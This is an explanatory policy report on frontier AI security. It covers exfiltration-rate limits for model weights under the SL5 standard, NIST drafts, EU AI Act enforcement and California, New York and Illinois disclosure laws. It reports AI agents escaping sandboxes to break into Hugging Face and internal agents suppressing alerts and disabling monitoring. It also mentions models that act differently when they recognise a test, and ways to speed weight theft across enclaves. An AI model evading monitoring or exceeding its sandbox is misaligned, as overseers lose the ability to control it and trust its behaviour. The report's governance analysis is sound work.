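Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the candidate and referees. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. To vet staff, a company has to rely on private sources that it can lawfully consult, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough without government help. They also question how closely a company could monitor its staff under the privacy laws of California,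 where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

### How long would the weights take to leave?

The standard also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If every other defence failed and nobody noticed the theft, the thief would still need a long time to copy the model. Copying weights of S bytes at a limit of R bytes per second takes S / R seconds.

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second, or about 3 years at 10 kilobytes per second.

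| Model, at one byte per parameter | 10 gigabits per second (a fast network link) | 1 megabyte per second | 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 13 minutes | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10 billion parameters | 8 seconds | 3 hours | 12 days |

Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the limit, which each organisation has to set according to its models and the threats it faces. A strict limit would also slow legitimate work. Text takes roughly four bytes per token, so 10 kilobytes per second would carry about 2,500 tokens per second. That may be plenty for a research team whose models send out summaries and plans, but a public chatbot with millions of users would need far more. Such differences may explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were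 ineffective and would greatly disrupt it.

The calculation assumes that the thief needs the whole model, at full size, from one enclave. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the time, though it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. If a developer kept copies in ten enclaves with the same limit, the thief could take a different tenth from each, and the theft would take less than four months instead of three years. A thief hiding among legitimate traffic could use only part of the capacity, so the theft would take longer.

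Limits on outgoing data protect smaller models less well. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Even under the stricter limit, a thief could copy out a distilled model with 10 billion parameters in 12 days. An outsider with access to a model can also distil it by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, which a limit on outgoing data has to let through.

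RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers even smaller secrets: the methods and know-how behind AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation or read off a screen. Insiders can also avoid the network altogether, because transfers too large for the limit have to go by encrypted physical media, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Security then depends on who has the encryption keys and whether the second person in the room is watching.

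### NIST's data-centre draft and control overlays

The US government is working on the same problem in more general terms. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines threats to the computing environment of AI data centres, including model theft, distillation and insiders, and counts AI agents as insiders. NIST's information technology laboratory and CAISI jointly produced the draft, SP 800-239. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026.

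The draft's advice would suit almost any large AI data centre. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log queries and answers, keep checking the identity of users and devices, and require human approval for critical steps. They mention that some high-security centres can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, but they do not propose a design. They leave buildings, staff and the supply chain to a separate effort, so for now the draft omits most of what the SL5 Standard puts first.

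The two texts are hard to reconcile on training that spans several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model across them, and discuss how attackers might target such connections. The SL5 Standard would forbid direct links between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make multi-site training infeasible. They suggest, as one option, that sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

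NIST is also writing its own overlays for AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases, including security controls for developers. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. By then NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but listed no draft for developers. NIST has also drafted a related overlay for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025).

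Private companies are free to ignore all of these texts. But the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST publications often end up in contracts, and that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53. An overlay on that catalogue could end up in contracts too.

### How secure are developers now?

The public evidence is thin and consists mostly of plans and outside estimates. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) reviewed two developers' commitments. Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since, and a company's actual security can be better or worse than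 its plan.

A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. That may be too high, because SL3 should withstand insiders, and OpenAI's own test agents broke into its research systems in July 2026. But the agents were not trying to steal weights, so the incident did not directly test how well the weights were protected.

Current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, the top level, and on the present course AI will probably automate AI research before it does, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Task Force is trying to change that course. Its engineers are building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of them by the research programme MATS. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* also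 mentions a new version of the standard and work with NIST and developers on voluntary industry standards.

### Could SL5 become an international standard?

Agreement between rival states is difficult because they are the attackers that SL5 should stop. A government that hopes to steal a competitor's weights has little reason to help protect them. Its intelligence service might also learn from the negotiations which defences the other side trusts.

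Rival states do have a common interest in the lower levels. No government is likely to want a crime syndicate or terrorist group to obtain a model that can help make weapons, so a shared standard at SL3 would be easier to negotiate. It could also make the requirements of existing laws more specific, such as the EU's cybersecurity duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Allies could agree on stricter standards, and any country can adopt SL5 for its own developers without an international agreement.

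The current text would need a lot of rewriting for use abroad. It relies on American intelligence rules for buildings and American shielding specifications, and does not specify how to vet people who are not US citizens. Some parts already have international equivalents; for example, the US standard for encryption devices adopts ISO/IEC standards. A committee could put much of the rest in neutral terms, as ETSI did with British guidance.

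The standard treats the developer's own government as a potential helper, but RAND warns that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. A company there could implement every control and still have to give the government access to its weights.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, fall outside this scheme, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Publication has benefits. Guo and Tomlinson note that people can study open models, adapt them and run them privately on their own machines. An international rule requiring SL5 for all frontier models would in effect ban publishing their weights. If the rule covered only closed models, the publication of a model with similar ability would remove much of the reason for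 guarding them.

RAND proposes deciding case by case whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Thiergart and colleagues likewise reserve SL5 for models above a capability threshold, but they let each organisation set its own. An international standard would need a common threshold, and developers would have to test models against it before publishing the weights, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Countries that favour open models could still object to where the threshold is set.

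The cost would fall on the few companies that train frontier models. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. He argues that companies left alone will spend too little, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and because spending heavily on security may put a company behind its competitors. The second reason supports a common standard, which would impose similar costs on all of them. Nevo also wants the US government to lead construction of the facilities and own them, starting with small pilot sites. Other governments would have to decide whether to pay for their own facilities or leave their developers at a disadvantage.

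States would also want to check that others were complying, but inspections could leak secrets. An inspector who knows an enclave's layout, staff and network knows much of what a thief needs. RAND advises companies to treat details of their weight security as sensitive from SL4 upwards. The SL5 Standard avoids outside inspectors by letting a company's own security chief certify the site, but Thiergart and colleagues themselves question how much assurance that provides. Governments could certify sites on their own territory and tell other states only the result, although a rival might not believe it.

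The standard requires AI chips that can prove cryptographically which firmware and settings they are running. The proof is meant to reassure someone about to send the chip sensitive data, but treaty inspectors could in principle use it too, without seeing any weights. They would still not know whether an employee had taken a bribe or whether the company kept another copy of the model in a less secure building.

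## The EU AI Act: legal power to demand information from developers

Only the company knows for certain whether it keeps another copy of a model, and a government without legal powers can do little if the company declines to answer. The European Union has such powers under the AI Act, a regulation of June 2024 that applies directly in all 27 member countries. The Act lets the European Commission question any developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, test the model, and fine developers that refuse to cooperate. The Commission does most of this work through its AI Office. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in.

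### Duties for all models and extra duties for the largest

Article 53 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets four duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers that release a model under a free, open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

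The European Commission's *Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for the documentation. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from developers and civil society. The form shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, so these companies receive less than the regulator can ask for.

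Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance to public health or security. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Most of the American state bills that CSIS compared use a threshold ten times higher.

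A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject this. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users.

According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

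The threshold may already be too low for its purpose. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had counted three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed the extra duties would apply to only 5 to 15 developers. They warned in 2025 that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many far from the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the chairs urged it to consider doing so or to add tests of capability.

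### From a question to a recall

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can begin by asking a developer in writing for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer may have its lawyers reply but remains responsible for their answers.

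The Commission can fine a developer solely for failing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It does not need to show that the model is dangerous. In practice, a developer that ignores the first request can receive a second and risks a fine only after that, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

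If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member countries. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

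The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, specifies what access the Commission may request. This includes access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can request every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

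The Commission would set the terms of an EU evaluation, whereas OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator with an arrangement like METR's, which included free use of OpenAI's models, would probably have to explain it. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

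After finding a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before completing a full investigation. There must be initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release, because the Act does not require developers to get approval beforehand.

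Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, fails to supply information or access, or ignores a required measure. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

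### The safety framework and the model report

Article 55 gives few details of how to comply with its four broad duties. Those details are in the Code's safety and security chapter, which is online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs the chapter must produce two main documents, one on how it manages risk in general and the other on a particular model.

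The general document is the safety framework, in which the developer divides each major risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer states which safety and security measures each tier requires, when it expects to reach the next tier, and who in the company is responsible. It then decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must not continue developing, offering or using the model until it has reduced them.

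The developer thus sets the standard that its own model has to meet. The Code limits this freedom by requiring every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories also have to give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. But the Code does not set specific limits, such as how much help a model may give with a pathogen.

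In the model report, the developer must justify its decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let a reader check whether a model that failed a hacking test made a real attempt, which a score alone would not show.

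The developer must say which attackers its security measures are meant to stop and how those measures compare with international standards or guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. RAND's levels serve as a point of comparison, but the Code does not require SL5. A model less capable than one whose weights are already public is exempt from the security commitment.

The report also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to provide an update every six months.

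The AI Office may still receive the report too late to influence a release, and a model could have millions of users before any official has read the full test results. The developer has to provide the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, but it must immediately send an interim version with its main justification.

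### When outsiders have to test the model

The Act itself allows developers to do their own evaluations. Signatories of the Code must also bring in independent evaluators before release. According to CSIS, a developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find adequately qualified experts. It must justify the exception in the model report.

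Developers complained that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The compromise makes sense for a minor update to a well-tested model. The second exception is harder to defend. Few evaluators can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so developers of the newest models may find it easiest to justify not using one.

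The Code partly makes up for this after release. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

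### How quickly a developer has to report harm

Under the Code, the deadline for the first incident report depends on the type of harm. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and suspecting this with "reasonable likelihood" is enough for a report.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
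| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack. One possible reason is that an attack may still be spreading, while establishing whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death can take longer.

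In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff found evidence of the break-in on 20 July 2026. If the reporting period started then, the first report was due by 25 July. But the company had seen warning signs since late May. A developer that is slow to investigate its own alerts learns of an incident later, so its deadline for reporting is also later. To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in other sources, such as police reports, social media and complaints from users.

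### Who signed the Code, and what refusal changes

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The major Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on the list.

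Developers that refuse to sign the code still have all their duties under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show compliance in other appropriate ways. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a presumption of conformity, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. The Act's wording is slightly weaker, since it reserves that term for harmonised standards and lets developers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists.

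A company like Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It can probably expect more questions, and it cannot cite commitments under the Code in its favour if the Commission is deciding on a fine. However, the deadlines of 2 to 15 days do not bind it directly. The Act requires incident reports only "without undue delay", so in a dispute the Commission would have to argue how long that is, presumably by pointing to the deadlines the signatories accepted.

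### The first four months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. For example, public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI do not have to assess its effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

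The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information", though he did not find them simple. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of training data.

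In September, the Commission sharpened its tone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had by then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked for more information. Uuk's newsletter lists questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

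As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic or fined either company. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could begin in December or January, but a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

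Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the two cases as raising the question of whether the Act applies to incidents during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the exemption applies because both companies' models broke into other organisations during tests. OpenAI's position is stronger because it never meant to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

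The Commission could respond that the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the matter raised with Bloomberg. Article 55 partly supports this reading, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code's signatories also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A counterargument is that Article 55 applies only if the Act itself does, so it cannot cover an activity that Article 2 excludes.

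The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the agents' accidental escape would be hard to count as such a test. They did reach the real world, but OpenAI had meant to keep them in sandboxes.

The Commission may have a stronger legal basis for asking about models already on the market. Under the Code, a developer must update a model's report if a serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model" undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI what the break-in implied for its released models without claiming authority over the prototype. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, though a company may do that as a precaution.

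The exemption will matter more if developers keep their best models for internal use, as the SL5 Task Force expects. An introductory recital of the Act suggests that the rules do not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A company could use such a model to automate its research for months before the AI Office had a clear right to a report on it.

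### Is there a Brussels effect?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad. Companies may apply the rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or foreign legislatures may copy them. Apple, for example, gave the iPhone a USB-C port worldwide after the EU required one. If AI rules spread in the same way, the AI Act would already be an international standard in practice.

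CSIS doubts that this explains why European and American texts on frontier AI look so similar. It argues that the texts evolved together, with many of the same people involved. Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 and began work on the EU's Code soon after the bill was vetoed. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and a co-author of the California report on frontier AI. The same few companies and many of the same civil society groups commented on drafts on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS adds that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

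The compute threshold is good evidence for this account. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ FLOP, which became a benchmark for both the EU's negotiators and American state bills. The EU settled on a lower number, but most of the states kept Biden's. These states also define catastrophic harm more narrowly than the EU does, usually as at least 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and leave out the broader risks to society that the EU includes. If American legislators had been copying the EU, they would probably have adopted more of its rules on these points.

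CSIS has a reason to prefer its conclusion, since it wants Congress to build on the state laws and tells the US government not to see them as imports from Europe. Its evidence also concerns where the texts came from, but a company can follow EU rules worldwide regardless of who wrote them first. Researchers at Oxford found that developers' own safety frameworks largely match the Code. This does not settle whether the Code influenced the frameworks, because some of them are older. Anthropic published its first in 2023, so the Code's drafters could draw on it.

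The Act is likely to benefit users outside Europe more than it informs their governments. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests the model for weapons risks to comply with the Act, American and Indian users benefit too. But the AI Office receives the full model report in confidence, and the American and Indian governments get no copy. A company can also delay or restrict a model in Europe instead of changing it. The Commission does not seem to rely on the Act alone. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Commission is renewing its push for a global AI pact and raising the issue at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

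### Trade secrets, cost and capacity

Developers have a serious argument that mandatory reports could expose their trade secrets. A model report describes training methods, which a competitor could use without copying any weights. Spies may also target the regulator, and a developer gains little from its own excellent security if they can steal the same information from the regulator in Brussels.

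Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, and must secure the data and delete them when they are no longer needed. Outside experts must have adequate security procedures before the Commission appoints them. If the Commission intends to disclose information a company considers secret, it must warn the company and give it a week to object.

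Confidential information is hardest to protect in a formal proceeding, because the accused developer has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include documents from its competitors. The Commission gives the developer redacted copies. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full versions, and they may not share the contents with the developer. The EU uses similar arrangements in competition cases, which often involve rivals' secrets.

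The Commission may require a developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which keeps the developer from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them. This could weaken security, because the logs would also help reveal an intruder using an evaluator's account. Evaluating the model on the developer's premises, on machines that the Commission controls, would reduce this conflict, and the rules allow the Commission to specify the technical means of access.

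Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the AI Office is asking good questions, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary. However, Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. Other governments could use such agreements to get information from the EU's reports.

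The cost of compliance is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Most of them already write safety frameworks and test for dangerous capabilities, and safety reports cost them little compared with training a frontier model. Smaller companies may provide less detail, and a developer can cover several related models in one report. But as computing gets cheaper, the objection becomes stronger. If the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, a modest company whose model is well behind the frontier will eventually have to do the same work as OpenAI, with little gain in safety. Raising the threshold would help such companies more than weakening the duties would.

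The AI Office's limited capacity is the most serious of the three problems. In 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the staff but wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody time to follow frontier AI developments. They also recommended copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts far more than the usual government salary and recruits them faster.

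Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also requested. It can hire outside experts for evaluations. Its follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that its staff are reading the companies' answers closely.

In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission already has the legal right to ask for a model's weights, but to check developers' answers it would need engineers who can run the model, draw out its full abilities and notice when it behaves differently because it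 recognises a test.

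## California, New York and Illinois: laws that require safety disclosure

California, New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI. These laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report some matters to the state in confidence, and they forbid developers to mislead anyone about either. None of them gives officials the right to test a model.

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it would have set larger penalties and required developers to take steps against misuse of their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", KQED reports. He then convened a group of experts, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which the California State Assembly describes as a narrower,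 "light-touch" law based on their recommendations. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so it does not meet the objection in his veto message.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. New York repealed the first version of its RAISE Act before it took effect and replaced it with a text close to California's SB 53. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026), who photographed the ceremony. Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

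| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and, for incidents, also the attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
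| Deadline if life is at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

### Who has to comply

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later rounds of training. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

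The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it also exempts laboratories with billions in investment and no product yet. Such a laboratory could train one of the world's best models and have only the lighter duties, such as a short report at release, and the main penalty clauses would not apply to it. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the legislature raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

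Illinois does not require large developers to publish a safety framework until 2028. The clause on reports at release has no such delay, so from 2027 developers apparently have to summarise assessments made under such a framework. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires one.

### What developers have to publish

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company also has to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, though it does not have to follow any particular one.

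New York's wording is slightly stricter. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each one.

The developer must then follow its own framework. It may weaken a promise, as four leading companies had done by July 2026, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

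A second document, the transparency report, is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, it contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets the requirement. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare companies.

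Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

No official has to approve the redactions, and none of the three laws automatically gives the state an unredacted framework. A developer could redact the test score at which it would delay a release, and the state might discover this only through an investigation. By contrast, signatories of the EU's Code must give the AI Office the full text. New York may close some of this gap, because its new office can write rules requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

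### How informative are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when they would pause development.

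These grades are for documents, and a company may take precautions that it does not write down. The criteria also go well beyond what the states require. But most outsiders can see only the document, and they can check little if it is vague.

SB 53 may even encourage vagueness. It penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious developer has reason to promise little that is specific enough to break. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *Fortune* and quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance".

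### Models used only inside the company

A developer does not have to produce a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. The framework must still cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months. A developer in California can set a different reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, while in New York the state has to agree to the change. All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests.

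None of the laws specifies what a summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose information about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The proposal covers models that are also on sale if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or training other models.

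On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal use they account for. On usage, it would state whether models typically work for seconds, hours or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. On safety measures, it would state whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors. On governance, it would describe prohibited uses and state roughly how many employees have access.

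Some of this information would interest competitors. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal use, for instance, could reveal a new model months before its release and push rivals to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They concede that this does not protect a company from a regulator who finds its practices alarming, though disclosure is partly meant to let regulators find such practices.

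The questions about testing safeguards are probably the most valuable, because a summary that only listed a company's monitoring tools would not have revealed either of the following problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

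### Which incidents count

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and it is narrow. A developer has to report four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
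- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception do not count.

If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's best model, the developer would not have to tell California, New York or Illinois unless someone was hurt. The EU's Code calls for a report of the same theft within five days.

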